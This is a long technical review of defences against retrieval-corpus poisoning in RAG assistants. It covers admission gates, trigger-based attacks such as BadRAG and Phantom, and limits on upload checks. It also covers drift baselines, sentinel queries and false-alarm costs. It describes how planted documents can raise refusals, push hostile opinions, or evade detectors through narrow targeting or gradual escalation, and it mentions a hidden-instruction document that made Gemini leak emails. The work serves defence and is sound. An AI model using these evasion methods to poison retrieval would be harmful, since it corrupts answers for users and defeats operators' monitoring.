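The gate makes a broad attack harder but doesn't rule it out, because it scores each document separately. The operator also has to watch how many documents arrive and from whom. A shop that normally adds ten pages a day would notice 715 new ones. For a service that indexes 100,000 web pages a day, the same number would add only 0.7%, which could easily be normal variation.

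Pathak and Sharma propose a monitor that checks whether many documents below the threshold are gathering in one region of the embedding space, but they report no results for it. It suits an attack on one subject. A broad attack would spread its documents over many regions, so the operator would also need to count uploads by account or website. Those counts are less useful if the attacker controls many accounts.

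### Attacks that affect few queries

An attacker who doesn't need breadth can avoid most of this problem. In *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted six vectors aimed at eight queries in each of five small synthetic collections. The planted vectors reached 75% to 100% of those queries and 12% to 38% of other queries on the same topic. They reached none of 40 queries on other topics, so a monitor that averaged over all topics would have registered only a small change.

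Trigger-based attacks can affect a wider range of questions, but only those that contain the trigger. The survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) distinguishes attackers who plant documents for this purpose from attackers who tamper with the training of the retriever or the language model. *BadRAG* and *Phantom*, both from 2024, are early methods that plant documents.

With Contriever, Xue and colleagues' *BadRAG* passages reached the top ten for 99% to 100% of questions with the trigger, but only 0.12% to 0.54% of questions without it. With two other retrievers, the passages reached the top ten for between 17% and 82% of questions with the trigger and at most 0.35% of those without it.

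In *Phantom*, Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2024) used a single planted document and triggers that occur naturally in questions, such as brand names. They tested 25 questions per trigger and repeated each test three times. With Llama 3, the attack raised the refusal rate for questions about the iPhone from 6.7% to 74.6%. However, the method failed in the benchmark by Zhang, Xin and colleagues.

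Even the stronger result would barely change the refusal rate on the shop's control chart. If 0.5% of questions mention the brand, an increase of 67.9 percentage points in their refusal rate raises the overall rate by only 0.34 points, from 4% to about 4.3%. The brand would have to appear in about 2.8% of questions before the average window reached the chart's limit of 5.9%.

A separate chart for the brand would show the attack clearly. The shop gets about ten questions a day that mention the brand and would normally refuse fewer than one of them. During the attack it would refuse seven or eight. An alarm set at five refusals out of ten would go off on about 98% of attack days and about one in 4,000 harmless days. With 200 such charts, the operator would get a false alarm about every 20 days. Separate charts would work only if one of them matched the trigger.

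Attackers may also have goals other than causing refusals. When Chaudhari and colleagues tried to make models express a hostile opinion about a company or person, the attack succeeded on 80% to 96% of questions, compared with none before the attack. Those answers would not count toward the refusal rate.

Test questions with known answers also miss such an attack unless some of them contain the trigger. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) measured this with a compromised retriever, which is a different attack from planting documents. The answers' F1 score changed by at most 1.92 points on ordinary questions, but fell by 18.8 to 30.9 points on questions with the trigger. One trigger was the common word "author", and the score fell by 13.9 to 34.7 points on 90 unmodified questions containing it.

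Xue and colleagues suggest examining single queries instead of averages, by hiding one word of the query at a time and recording how much the retrieval score drops. Hiding a one-word trigger causes an unusually large drop. Detecting a two-word trigger requires hiding two words at once, and the operator doesn't know how long the trigger is. Hiding more words also makes harmless queries look more like triggered ones. Xue and colleagues don't report a false positive rate.

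Keeping an attack narrow can be difficult too. Thornton required two planted documents to reach the top five for a target query while appearing for fewer than 30% of a few harmless queries. Only three of 50 attacks on the security forum met both conditions, even though the 30% limit is more than 400 times the gate's threshold.

### A limit on what any check at upload can detect

In *Coverage Is Not Containment*, Pathak and Sharma (2026), who earlier proposed the admission gate, study a very narrow attack in which ten documents target one question. They report that the gate admits all ten documents, which can then take all ten places in the results. In a test with ordinary prose and the language model Qwen2.5-7B, the planted claim appeared in the answers to 88% of the targeted questions. It never appeared without the planted documents. A perplexity filter with a 1% false positive rate flagged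 none of the planted documents.

The attack is targeted. To cover half of the collection's 10,200 questions in the same way, an attacker would need up to 51,000 documents, or fewer if some served several questions.

The paper also proves a limit for every test that sees only the embeddings of documents uploaded together and the sentinel queries. Let A be the probability distribution of attack uploads and B the distribution of harmless ones. Whatever rule the test uses,

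recall − false positive rate ≤ TV(A, B)

TV is the total variation distance, which measures how much two distributions differ. If uploads fall into a number of kinds x,

TV(A, B) = ½ Σ |A(x) − B(x)|

It is 0 when the distributions are the same and 1 when they don't overlap.

For example, suppose a test can see only how similar the documents in an upload are to each other:

| Documents in the upload | Share of harmless uploads | Share of attack uploads |
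|---|---|---|
| Very similar | 10% | 30% |
| Fairly similar | 30% | 40% |
| Not very similar | 60% | 30% |

The differences are 20, 10 and 30 percentage points. Half of their sum is 30 points, so the distance is 0.3. If the operator flags the first two kinds, recall is 70% and the false positive rate is 40%, a gap of 30 points. If the operator flags only the first kind, the rates are 30% and 10%, a gap of 20 points.

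No other rule can produce a gap of more than 30 points between recall and the false positive rate. Flagging a kind of upload raises recall by that kind's share of attacks and the false positive rate by its share of harmless uploads, so the gap is largest when the operator flags exactly the kinds that are more common among attacks than among harmless uploads.

The inequality gives an upper limit on recall, and a test's actual recall may be much lower. To keep the false positive rate at 1% in this example, the operator could flag only one in ten of the very similar uploads, chosen at random. Recall would then be 3%, although the inequality allows up to 31%.

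The inequality is standard mathematics and does not by itself show how dangerous an attack is. Broad hubs have much higher hub rates than most harmless documents, so the distance is large and the gate works well. The limit becomes a problem only when attack uploads closely resemble harmless ones, and whether they do must be measured.

### How closely attacks resemble harmless uploads

Pathak and Sharma first tried two checks on groups of uploads, one for similarity between the documents and one for sentinels that several documents share. Together with the gate, these checks reduced the number of places the attack could take from ten to 4.5 on average. Allowing a false alarm rate of up to 10% didn't lower this number further. In a collection of general web text, the attack could still take 7.8 places.

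The group checks took about a tenth as long as inserting a document into the index. In systems that split the index across several servers, they work only if they cover the uploads to all servers together, because a check of one server's uploads could miss the group.

The next test used a classifier trained on thousands of attack and harmless uploads. Its inputs were all the measurements described above and others, such as the shape of each group in the embedding space. It separated attacks from ordinary harmless uploads with an AUROC of 1.00. Most of the harmless uploads lay close to many sentinels, while the attacks had few nearby. The classifier was therefore detecting an unusual location, which a harmless upload on a niche subject could also have.

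To test this, Pathak and Sharma took groups of real documents on the same topic and moved their vectors to locations where an attack could also pass the gate. The AUROC fell to 0.46, about the same as guessing. When they set the classifier to a 1% false positive rate on a mixture of harmless uploads that included the moved groups, it caught 4.2% of the attacks and flagged 3.8% of the moved groups.

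These results depend heavily on how common such niche uploads are. If all the false alarms came from the moved groups, those groups made up about 26% of the harmless uploads (1% divided by 3.8%). If they made up only 1%, an operator could flag every upload in those locations and catch nearly all the attacks at a false positive rate of about 1%. If they made up 5%, the same false positive rate would allow a recall of about 20%. Pathak and Sharma moved the groups to those locations themselves and don't report how many real uploads fall there.

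A classifier's failure to separate two distributions doesn't prove that they are the same, since a better classifier might find a difference. The low recall is evidence that the distance is close to zero, but the proof covers only the inequality.

Despite the combined checks, the attack took between 7.6 and 9.3 of the ten places with all five retrievers tested. Pathak and Sharma used only English text and a fixed collection, and they note that systems combining embeddings with word matching might behave differently.

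### Detecting a narrow attack from query demand

Once users start asking questions, the operator can see which questions retrieve the new documents. A useful upload about a new product should come up for various questions about it, while documents planted for one question may come up for few others. Pathak and Sharma built a detector that raises an alarm when most of a query's results are recent and hardly any other query retrieves the same group of new documents.

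They tested it on 300 attacks and 300 legitimate uploads. It caught all the attacks at a 1% false positive rate, and they report that it flagged none of the 714 harmless queries that retrieved the legitimate uploads. Since it missed none of the 300 attacks, its true recall under the same conditions is probably at least 99%.

The paper attributes the increase from 4.2% to 100% to seeing demand, although the two figures come from different tests. The 300 legitimate uploads attracted an average of about 2.4 queries each, if every query retrieved only one of them. A harmless upload on a very narrow subject might attract only one query. If the shop added several pages about a rare spare part and one customer asked about it, those pages would be new and would attract almost no other queries, just like an attack. The false positive rate could therefore be much higher for the kind of niche upload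 that the classifier failed on.

Thornton's detector, which also used query records, found at most two thirds of the planted documents at a lower false positive rate. It looked for a different pattern, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they are a reason to doubt that demand would give 100% recall elsewhere.

Pathak and Sharma acknowledge that the signal weakens when many people ask the targeted question, when the planted documents serve several questions, or when the documents are no longer recent. An attacker can also distort the record of demand by sending queries. Because a broad attack would attract many different queries, this detector would classify its documents as popular, so they recommend using the detector alongside the admission gate. They did not test the two together on attacks of intermediate breadth, in which each document reaches two or three sentinels.

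Inspecting retrieved documents without data on demand is less effective. In *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, Li, Guo and Xu (2026) planted three passages per question that made the same false claim in different words. Their detector scores how similar the retrieved passages are to each other and to the query. Its AUROC was only 0.657 to 0.740 across seven embedding models, because accurate passages about the same fact also resemble each other. Always removing the most suspicious group of passages cut the attack's success rate from 57.6% to 16.7% on questions where a planted passage was retrieved, but it also cut accuracy without an attack from 32.8% to 19.2%.

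A detector that relies on demand can assess a document only after users have retrieved it. Xu and colleagues make new documents retrievable at once, but limit this exposure by hiding any that haven't passed a separate check by a deadline. In tests where the checks had fallen behind, the deadline reduced the median number of poisoned retrievals from 34 to 7. Checking every document before release eliminated this exposure, but delayed harmless documents by 6.3 seconds, compared with 3 milliseconds under the deadline system. The deadline can also temporarily hide harmless documents that are still waiting for their check. A planted document that wrongly passes the check stays retrievable after the deadline.

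## Why ordinary change in documents and queries sets off alarms

Most of these detectors compare new data with a baseline, a record of normal behaviour. If the shop launches a new range of shoes, replaces its embedding model or enters the Christmas season, normal behaviour changes and the baseline becomes outdated. These changes can trigger the same alarms as an attack, and most operators probably see them far more often than attacks.

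### Which signals each change affects

The table lists the usual harmless causes of these alarms. The effects follow from how retrieval works and have not been measured on a live system. "Scores" are the top similarity and the mean similarity of the top-k results.

| Harmless change | Retrieval counts and scores | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk upload | For fixed queries, scores rise or stay the same and older documents lose places | Refusals may fall |
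| Deletion | For fixed queries, scores fall or stay the same and remaining documents gain places | Refusals may rise |
| New embedding model | All scores and hub rates can change | Some answers change |
| New way of splitting pages | Hub rates change with the number of documents, and scores change too | Some answers change |
| Approximate index that misses more neighbours | For fixed queries, scores fall or stay the same | Refusals may rise |
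| News event | Documents on one topic gain places, and scores fall if nothing covers the news | Refusals may rise on that topic |
| Season | Certain topics gain and lose places every week or year | Refusals may rise and fall with them |
| New user group | Scores change with wording or language | Refusals may rise |
| New answering model | No change | Refusals and support scores can both change |

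A hub-rate threshold means something different when the index changes size. With k = 20, the average hub rate falls from 0.4% to 0.2% when the index grows from 5,000 to 10,000 documents. Splitting each of the 5,000 documents into four would lower the average to 0.1%. Deletions raise the average. If the shop removes last season's returns pages, its general contact page may take their places in the search results and become a natural hub, although nobody has edited it.

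When the embedding model changes, the old score baseline no longer applies. Pathak and Sharma measured how close the queries on each topic lay to the centre of all queries. The average cosine similarity was 0.47 with one model and 0.96 with another, so a score that is unusually high under one can be ordinary under the other.

If the model changes for queries but not for stored documents, the same query gets a different vector, which no longer matches an index built with the old model. *Query Drift Compensation* (2025) describes this problem and proposes estimating the shift from current queries and subtracting it. An operator who did this would still need a new baseline, because an estimated correction won't reproduce the old scores exactly.

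When an approximate index misses a neighbour, it returns a lower-scoring document instead, so the scores look as if someone had deleted documents. Running a few hundred queries with exact search would distinguish the two cases. If exact search returns the missing documents, they are still in the collection and the index missed them.

### Finding the cause by replay

The operator can separate changes in documents from changes in queries by keeping a copy of the old index and a sample of old queries. Let R(q, i) be the refusal rate when queries from period q run on the index from period i, with the same embedding and answering models throughout. The total change is

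R(new, new) − R(old, old) = [R(old, new) − R(old, old)] + [R(new, new) − R(old, new)]

The first bracket measures document change, because it uses the same queries on two indexes. The second measures query change, because it uses two sets of queries on the same index.

Suppose the shop's refusal rate rises from 4.0% in November to 7.5% in December, above the control chart's limit of 5.9%. The operator replays 1,000 questions from each month on both indexes. All the numbers here are invented.

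| | November index | December index |
|---|---|---|
| November questions | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| December questions | 9.0% | 7.5% |

Document change accounts for 0.5 percentage points of the increase and query change for 3.0 points. Most of the increase therefore comes from customers asking about things the help pages don't cover, such as gift vouchers. The December uploads helped with those questions, since the system would have refused 9.0% of them with the November index.

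The split depends on the order of the comparison. On the November index, the change in questions adds 5.0 points, and the new documents then take away 1.5. The operator should therefore look at all four numbers instead of just the two brackets.

The increase of 0.5 points on the November questions still needs an explanation. As with the test questions, the operator can list the ones that the assistant previously answered and now refuses, then read the documents that are newly retrieved for them. If the uploads came in 16 batches and one batch is responsible, the operator can find it in four more replays by leaving out half of the remaining candidates each time.

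Replay shows where a change came from but not whether anyone intended harm, so a clumsy bulk upload and a planted one both appear as document change. An attack aimed only at gift vouchers would not affect the November row but would show up in the December row, where new documents should reduce refusals. Replaying 4,000 answers also adds the equivalent of two days of the shop's normal load. Comparing only the retrieved documents takes much less computation.

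The closest published work from deployed systems is *Re:CAP* (Joshi, Bhathena and colleagues, 2026), a method from JPMorgan Chase for checking what a retriever has missed. A language model lists the topics an answer covers and writes questions about topics that seem to be missing. The same retriever then looks for documents on those topics, and each relevant topic it finds counts as a gap. Joshi and colleagues intend the audit mainly for operators about to switch to a new index, embedding model or ranking method. Each audited query takes 250 to 500 language-model calls, so the audit can cover only a sample of queries.

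Joshi and colleagues' results show why an operator needs to measure the noise in a replay. Switching between keyword search and combined keyword and embedding search changed the average number of gaps per query by 0.28. Repeated runs with identical settings had a standard deviation of 0.19, so comparing one run before an upgrade with one after it could easily mislead. They also ran the method on 400 queries from two live systems, but did not measure how often harmless changes would trigger an alarm.

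### Separating the causes without an old index

Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, describes a statistical method that needs only records from two periods. Let X be an input, Y its outcome, and Z the period it came from. For the shop, X could be a question and Y whether the assistant refused it. The method uses the identity

I(Z; X, Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y | X)

Here I is mutual information, which is zero when two variables are independent. I(Z; X) measures how much information the questions alone give about the period, and I(Z; Y | X) measures how much more the outcomes add once the question is known.

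I(Z; Y | X) stays at zero if customers only start asking about different subjects, but rises if the same questions start getting different outcomes. Poisoning could cause this rise, but so could a harmless new answering model. When the two periods share almost no questions, the data can't show whether the outcomes have changed, so Oda's detector reports that the periods can't be compared.

The detector raised no false alarms in 40 simulated runs, but with so few runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 9%. Oda tested it on synthetic data and a set of insect measurements, not on RAG queries, whose embeddings have far more dimensions.

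### How often drift detectors raise false alarms

No published study appears to have measured how often ordinary change triggers alarms in a deployed RAG system. The available evidence comes from other kinds of machine learning, where researchers call the tools that raise such alarms drift detectors.

In *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?*, Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues (2022) tested drift detectors on two real datasets with known dates of change. One contains Australian electricity prices before and after a market reform in May 1997, and the other contains a week of flights, with the weekend treated as the change. Fourteen of the 16 versions of detectors that use only the inputs flagged every batch from before the change in both datasets. Only one version detected the electricity reform without a false alarm, and it detected nothing in the flight data.

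These rates are rough because the flight data had only two unchanged batches, Wednesday and Thursday. The detectors may also have found real differences, since they compared late April with almost a full year of electricity records, and flight data from Wednesday and Thursday with data from Monday and Tuesday. For someone looking for an attack, an alarm set off by ordinary variation would be false even though the data did change.

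Detectors can also raise alarms when nothing has changed at all. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, drew 30 daily batches at random from the same census data. One of the detectors, the population stability index (PSI), sorts values into ten bins and compares the share a of new values in each bin with the share b of old ones:

PSI = Σ (a − b) ln(a/b)

The usual alarm threshold is 0.2. The table shows the average number of false-alarm days out of 30 for the PSI, for a classifier trained to tell old data from new, and for the KS test.

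| Values per batch | PSI | Classifier | KS test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 29.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 250 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

Sampling noise explains much of the PSI's poor performance. With ten bins and a large reference set, chance alone gives an average PSI of about 9/n for a batch of n values. That is 0.18 when n is 50, just below the threshold, and 0.045 when n is 200.

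The KS results look too good. A test at the 5% level should give 1.5 false alarms in 30 days even on one feature, and this dataset has 14. The alarm rule may have been stricter than the paper describes. Singh also writes that correcting for the number of features tested substantially reduced false alarms, but the tables show the same counts with and without the correction.

In Oda's tests on synthetic data, detectors that watch a model's error rate differed widely in how often they raised false alarms at their default settings. The false alarm rate was 0.13 for Page-Hinkley, 0.18 for ADWIN, 0.65 for DDM and 1.00 for EDDM. DDM and EDDM raised false alarms on unchanging data at every setting Oda tried. Page-Hinkley avoided them only when its threshold was so high that it missed every change in one group of tests.

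*Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence from a working system, the data that trains Instagram's recommendation models. Engineers at Meta, which owns Instagram, had set alerts for features with a sudden rise in missing values, but silenced them because too many were false alarms. Comparing a new day only with the day before or with one long-term average also caused false alarms, since people use the app differently at weekends and on major shopping days.

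Shankar and colleagues instead compared each day with many individual earlier days, and raised an alarm only when a whole group of related features looked wrong. At a threshold that caught at least 90% of failures, precision averaged 2.1 times that of an existing method. But failures occurred on between 17% and 59% of days, depending on the dataset and the definition of failure. Poisoning is presumably much rarer, so the same detector would have much lower precision. The data covered only two summer months, so the study did not test the method on Christmas or Black Friday.

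### Frozen and rolling baselines

A frozen baseline keeps the data from one period until someone replaces it. Attackers can't change it afterwards, but false alarms become more common as harmless changes accumulate. A rolling baseline uses only recent data, such as the past seven days, so it adapts automatically to harmless changes, but also to attacks.

Shankar and colleagues give a simple version of a rolling rule. If Q(t) is a daily measure, such as the refusal rate, its normal range is

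mean of the past 7 days ± z × standard deviation of the past 7 days

With z = 3, this rule can stop raising alarms while an attack continues. Suppose an attack raises the shop's refusal rate from 4% to 30% in one day and keeps it there. The alarm goes off on the first day. On the second day, the past week contains six values of 4% and one of 30%, with a mean of 7.7% and a standard deviation of 9.1 points. That day's 30% is only 2.45 standard deviations above the mean, so the alarm stops, and an operator who dismissed the first alarm as a glitch would not get another.

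A gradual attack can avoid even that first alarm. With 2,000 answers a day, the normal refusal rate of 4% has a daily standard deviation of 0.44 points. Suppose an attacker adds documents slowly enough to raise the rate by 0.5 points a day. Once the rise has lasted a week, the mean of the past seven days lags four days behind, or 2 points. The rise also inflates the standard deviation, which becomes

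√(0.44² + (2 × 0.5)²) ≈ 1.09

The refusal rate is then about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. This deviation peaks at about 2.3 on the third day, so the alarm usually doesn't go off while the rate climbs to 19% in a month. With a frozen baseline, the limit would be 5.3%, and the average rate would pass it on the third day.

The rolling rule also gives more false alarms than a three-standard-deviation threshold normally would, because seven days are too few to estimate a standard deviation well. Even if daily values are independent and follow a bell curve, the rule flags 3% to 4% of ordinary days, or 11 to 15 a year. With an accurately known standard deviation, it would flag about one a year.

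The operator can avoid some of these problems by using both kinds of baseline. The rolling one catches sudden changes, and the frozen one shows how far the system has moved since someone last checked it. When the frozen baseline raises an alarm, the operator can replay queries to find the cause and replace the baseline only if the cause is harmless. Resetting it automatically is risky. Oda's detector makes the newest data its reference after each alarm, which is sensible when the world has changed, but after an attack it would make the poisoned answers part of the reference.

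### Seasonal, per-topic and external baselines

Predictable changes need separate baselines. Suppose the shop refuses 4% of questions on weekdays and 6% at weekends, when people ask about less common products. With a single limit of 5.9%, more than half of the weekend windows would trigger an alarm, which is about two alarms a week. A separate weekend baseline would prevent nearly all of these alarms.

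A seasonal baseline works for weekly patterns because the operator soon has many weekends to compare. But a shop that has been open for a year has data from only one December, and that data may be unusual or already poisoned. A seasonal baseline doesn't help with unprecedented news events either.

Separate baselines for each topic have a similar shortage of data. Pathak and Sharma tested a version of their admission gate that compared documents with normal hub rates for each of 500 topics. Each topic had only about 11 sentinel queries, so reaching one more changed a document's rate within that topic by about nine percentage points. With one of five embedding models, the per-topic gate held back 33% of harmless definitions and overviews. The per-topic gate detected no more attacks than the gate with one overall threshold, and it caught fewer planted text strings, 85% on average compared with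 91%.

An operator can also take the baseline from an external reference corpus, a separate collection that attackers can't add to. This helps against dilution, in which an attacker uploads so many documents that the collection's own statistics change. If planted documents with the highest hub scores make up 2% of a collection, a threshold that flags the top 1% misses half of them. A threshold taken from the external corpus would not change as the attacker uploaded more documents.

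Pathak and Sharma include such a baseline in their design and recommend updating it slowly. However, they calibrated their gate on documents from the same corpus they tested, so their results don't show how well an external baseline works. A reference corpus of general web pages might contain nothing like the shop's contact page, which could make that page look suspicious.

### When the sentinel queries go out of date

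Sentinel queries are also a baseline, because they represent what users normally ask. If the shop starts selling bicycles and all its sentinels are about shoes, a planted document could come up for every bicycle question without coming up for any sentinel, so the operator has to add bicycle questions to the set. Pathak (2026), in *Coverage Is Not Redundancy*, calculated how many queries a new hub can reach before the updated set detects it.

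The system first has to notice the new subject, which takes m questions. It then turns later questions on the subject into sentinels. Each sentinel whose top-k contains the hub is a witness against it, and the gate rejects the hub once it has T witnesses. If the hub already has c witnesses and each new question adds at most r more, the number of exposed queries is at least

m + ⌈(T − c)/r⌉

The brackets mean rounding up, and the second term is zero if the hub already has enough witnesses. In Pathak's main simulation, m was 5, T was 14 and c was 0. With one witness per question, this gives 5 + 14 = 19 exposed queries. With two it gives 5 + 7 = 12, and with four, 5 + 4 = 9.

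The formula follows from three assumptions. Rejecting the hub requires all T witnesses, new sentinels can only come from questions that someone has asked, and every such question on the new subject also retrieves the hub. Each witness therefore requires an exposed query, however fast the computers are. The operator must also recheck documents already in the index, because the hub passed the gate before the new sentinels existed.

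Waiting for 19 queries may take an hour or several weeks, depending on how common the topic is. If 1% of the shop's 2,000 daily questions are about bicycles, 19 of them arrive in about a day. If 0.1% are, they take nine or ten days.

A lower T would shorten the wait but cause more false alarms. Pathak set T at 14 witnesses for a false positive rate of 0.1%. The earlier gate had a target of 1% and a threshold of about four. If that threshold worked equally well here, the minimum would fall from 19 exposed queries to nine, but false alarms would be about ten times as frequent.

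An operator who stops updating the sentinels too early never catches the hub. Adding one bicycle question covers the subject, but one sentinel question is far fewer than 14. In a simulation of this policy, the hub reached 248 queries before the run ended, and it would have reached more in a longer run.

Updating the sentinels can also cause false alarms. If the shop has one good page about bicycles, that page comes up for nearly all the new questions and collects witnesses as quickly as a planted hub would. Pathak does not report how many useful pages the updated gate would remove this way.

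### The COVID-19 test

To study a real change in demand, Pathak used monthly records of how readers move between Wikipedia pages. The most visited pages of November and December 2019 served as sentinels, and those of March and April 2020 served as the new queries. The pandemic produced five new subject areas in which a hub would have needed 2 to 11 more witnesses to be rejected, with a median of 5. Noticing each area takes another five questions, so at least 7 to 16 queries would have been exposed, depending on the area.

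The simulated exposure matched these numbers exactly, but this is weak evidence because the simulation added sentinels by the same rules that lead to the formula. Pathak presents the match as a prediction that could have failed, though Pathak acknowledges the same problem in an earlier test on synthetic data, calling that fit "partly definitional".

In the test, six consecutive months of 2023 produced no new subject area, so a set of sentinels might work for months and then fail within weeks of a major event. But Wikipedia covers almost everything, and a shop's customers may turn to new subjects more often. The embedding model also matters. In a separate test, Pathak treated each of four subject collections as new. The existing sentinels left gaps in all four with BGE but covered all four with E5.

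### What happens when the index misses neighbours

Pathak also tested the gate on 8.8 million web passages with several kinds of approximate index. HNSW searches by moving between linked neighbours, IVF-Flat searches only some groups of similar vectors, and IVF-PQ also compresses the vectors. In these tests, the gate counted witnesses through the same index that served users.

| Index | True neighbours found | Queries that retrieve the hub in exact search | Queries for which the index returned it | Runs in which the gate caught the hub |
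|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact search | 100% | 17.5 | 17.5 | 100% |
| HNSW | 84% | 21.0 | 16.5 | 100% |
| HNSW | 64% | 31.5 | 16.5 | 100% |
| HNSW | 47% | 35.0 | 14.0 | 25% |
| IVF-Flat | 46% | 35.0 | 8.0 | 0% |
| IVF-PQ | 31% | 23.5 | 16.0 | 100% |

Even with exact search, the result is 17.5, below 19. Only 72% of the questions on the new subject retrieved the hub, because other documents ranked higher for the rest, so some of the first five questions did no harm. Replacing 5 with 0.72 × 5 in the formula gives 17.6.

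Pathak treats the exact-search column as the real risk, and the figure in that column doubles as the index gets worse. But users see only what the index returns, and the figure for those results fell. The greater danger with a poor index is that the gate may never collect enough witnesses, so the hub stays in place. This does not always happen when an index misses more neighbours. The compressed index found the fewest true neighbours but still caught the hub every time, probably because it missed some neighbours for every query instead of failing completely on a few.

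Counting witnesses with exact search fixes this, and it takes little compute because it involves only the sentinels. Users' searches can still use the approximate index. With this change, the gate caught the hub at every setting tested, and the exact-search figure returned to 17.5.

The formula applies to a subject on which the collection has few documents. When Pathak added all 25,000 documents on the new subject, only 9% of questions about it retrieved the hub, and exposure fell to five queries. A shop that uploads good bicycle pages before it starts selling bicycles would therefore give an attacker much less opportunity. Pathak did not test an attacker who moves to another new subject each time the operator adds sentinels.

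## What false alarms cost

A holiday sale or a new embedding model can set off an alarm when nobody has attacked the system. Someone then has to investigate, and in the meantime a useful page may stay out of the index or a customer may go without an answer. The total harm depends on the false positive rate and on what the detector flags and how often.

### Documents, queries and time windows

The table gives the number of false alarms in three cases.

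| What the detector flags | False positive rate | Harmless items checked | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents in an index of 1 million | 1% | about 1 million per scan | about 10,000 per scan |
| Hourly comparisons with a baseline | 1% | 8,760 a year | about 88 a year |
| Answers to 1 million queries a day | 0.1% | 1 million a day | 1,000 a day |

The hourly test raises an alarm about every four days, so one person could investigate them. The answer filter has a tenth of the test's false positive rate but withholds 1,000 sound answers every day.

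A rate measured per document also understates how many queries a filter affects. *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (2025) reports that its filter wrongly removes about 5% of legitimate documents or fewer. If each document had an independent 5% chance of removal and each query retrieved five, the share of queries losing at least one document would be

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

*GuardRAG* (2026) also counts its errors per harmless document, but it inspects ten candidates for each query. At the same 5% rate, 40% of queries would lose at least one candidate.

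TRACE, the detector that looks for recurring words, flags whole sets of documents. Its false positive rate rose when Chen and colleagues retrieved more documents per query, probably because harmless words are more likely to recur in a larger set.

### Precision when attacks are rare

Let b be the base rate, the share of items that are malicious. With recall r and false positive rate f, a detector flags a share b × r of all items correctly and a share (1 − b) × f wrongly. Therefore

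precision = b r / (b r + (1 − b) f)

Suppose an index of one million documents contains ten malicious ones, and a detector finds all ten at a 1% false positive rate. It also flags about 10,000 harmless documents, so its precision is about 0.1%, meaning that only 10 of roughly 10,010 flagged documents are malicious. The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.001% for half of the flagged documents to be malicious.

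The next table shows the precision of a detector with full recall at several base rates.

| Malicious share of the index | Precision at a 1% false positive rate | At 0.1% | At 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97.7% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| 2% | 67.1% | 95.3% | 100.0% |
| 0.1% | 9.1% | 50.0% | 99.0% |
| 0.001% (10 in 1 million) | 0.1% | 1.0% | 50.0% |

The lowest share of planted documents that Habler and colleagues tested was 0.1%, which is 100 times the base rate in the bottom row. Precision in such tests can therefore be far higher than an operator of a large index should expect.

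*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies the same arithmetic to software that searches computer logs for break-ins. Its example is a small installation with one million log records and two intrusions a day. Each intrusion affects ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. With full recall and a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, two thirds of the alarms would be correct. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be. Recall matters much less. Lowering it from 100% to 70% at the lower false positive rate reduces precision only from 66% to 58%.

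The precision of a test on time windows depends on how often attacks happen. If the hourly test detects one attack a year and raises one alarm for it, about one alarm in 89 is correct. With one attack every ten years, one alarm in 877 is correct.

### The record of real attacks

None of the studies discussed so far documents a broad poisoning attack on a deployed assistant, so the base rate is unknown. Chang and colleagues list three "real-world incidents", but none was such an attack. In one, called GeminiJack, a single shared Google document with hidden instructions made Google's Gemini leak private emails and files. In another, researchers showed that one document could make Microsoft 365 Copilot give false facts. Both were demonstrations, and neither was an attempt to spoil most of the assistant's answers.

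The third example, the Promptware Kill Chain, is closer to broad poisoning because researchers created hubs to deliver malware. It was also a research project, and Chang and colleagues don't report what share of queries the hubs reached.

The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that broad attacks are rare. Yang, Chen and colleagues point out in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* that companies seldom publish internal data about attacks on their systems. An operator may also mistake a broad attack for a bad update. The operator can still estimate the number of false alarms from clean data, but cannot estimate precision without assuming how often attacks occur.

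### Weighting false positives by traffic

A per-document false positive rate weights all harmless documents equally. Suppose the shop has 1,000 help pages and a gate holds back ten of them. The rate is 1%, but if one of the ten is a contact page that normally comes up for 30% of questions, its absence affects 600 of the shop's 2,000 questions a day.

An operator can allow for this by weighting each document by its hub rate:

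traffic-weighted false positive rate = (sum of hub rates of flagged harmless documents) / (sum of hub rates of all harmless documents)

Without an attack, the denominator of the traffic-weighted false-alarm rate is k, the number of documents retrieved per query. Pathak and Sharma tested an admission gate with k = 10. The gate flagged 862 of 1,000 natural hubs, and the median natural hub appeared in the results for 0.11% of sentinel queries. If that figure is typical, the flagged hubs fill 862 × 0.0011, or about 0.95, of the ten places for each query. The false-alarm rate is then at least 9% when weighted by traffic, compared with about 1% per document.

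If those places were scattered at random among the queries, about 61% of queries would lose at least one document. Pathak and Sharma did not measure this loss. It would occur if an operator ran the whole collection through the gate, since a gate that checks only new documents leaves existing hubs in place.

Losing a document doesn't always make the answer worse, because the next document in the ranking takes its place. *CleanBase* (2026) found that wrongly removing some documents could have a negligible effect if others contained the same information. Some natural hubs may also be irrelevant to many of the questions that retrieve them. But if the shop's contact page is the only one with the phone number, no other page can replace it.

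If reviewers can't read every flagged document, they could start with the ones that users retrieve most. This would restore the most used harmless pages first and also find the planted documents with the widest reach.

### Review time and delayed uploads

At two minutes each, checking 10,000 flagged documents would take 333 hours, or about eight weeks of full-time work for one person. If ten of the documents were planted, the reviewer would spend 33 hours for each one found.

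A gate creates review work continuously. A service that indexes 100,000 web pages a day and holds back 1% of them needs about 33 hours of review a day, which is more than four people can do in eight-hour shifts. With fewer reviewers, the queue grows and harmless pages wait longer to enter the index. A delay of several days may not matter for an old manual, but it could make a page about a product recall useless.

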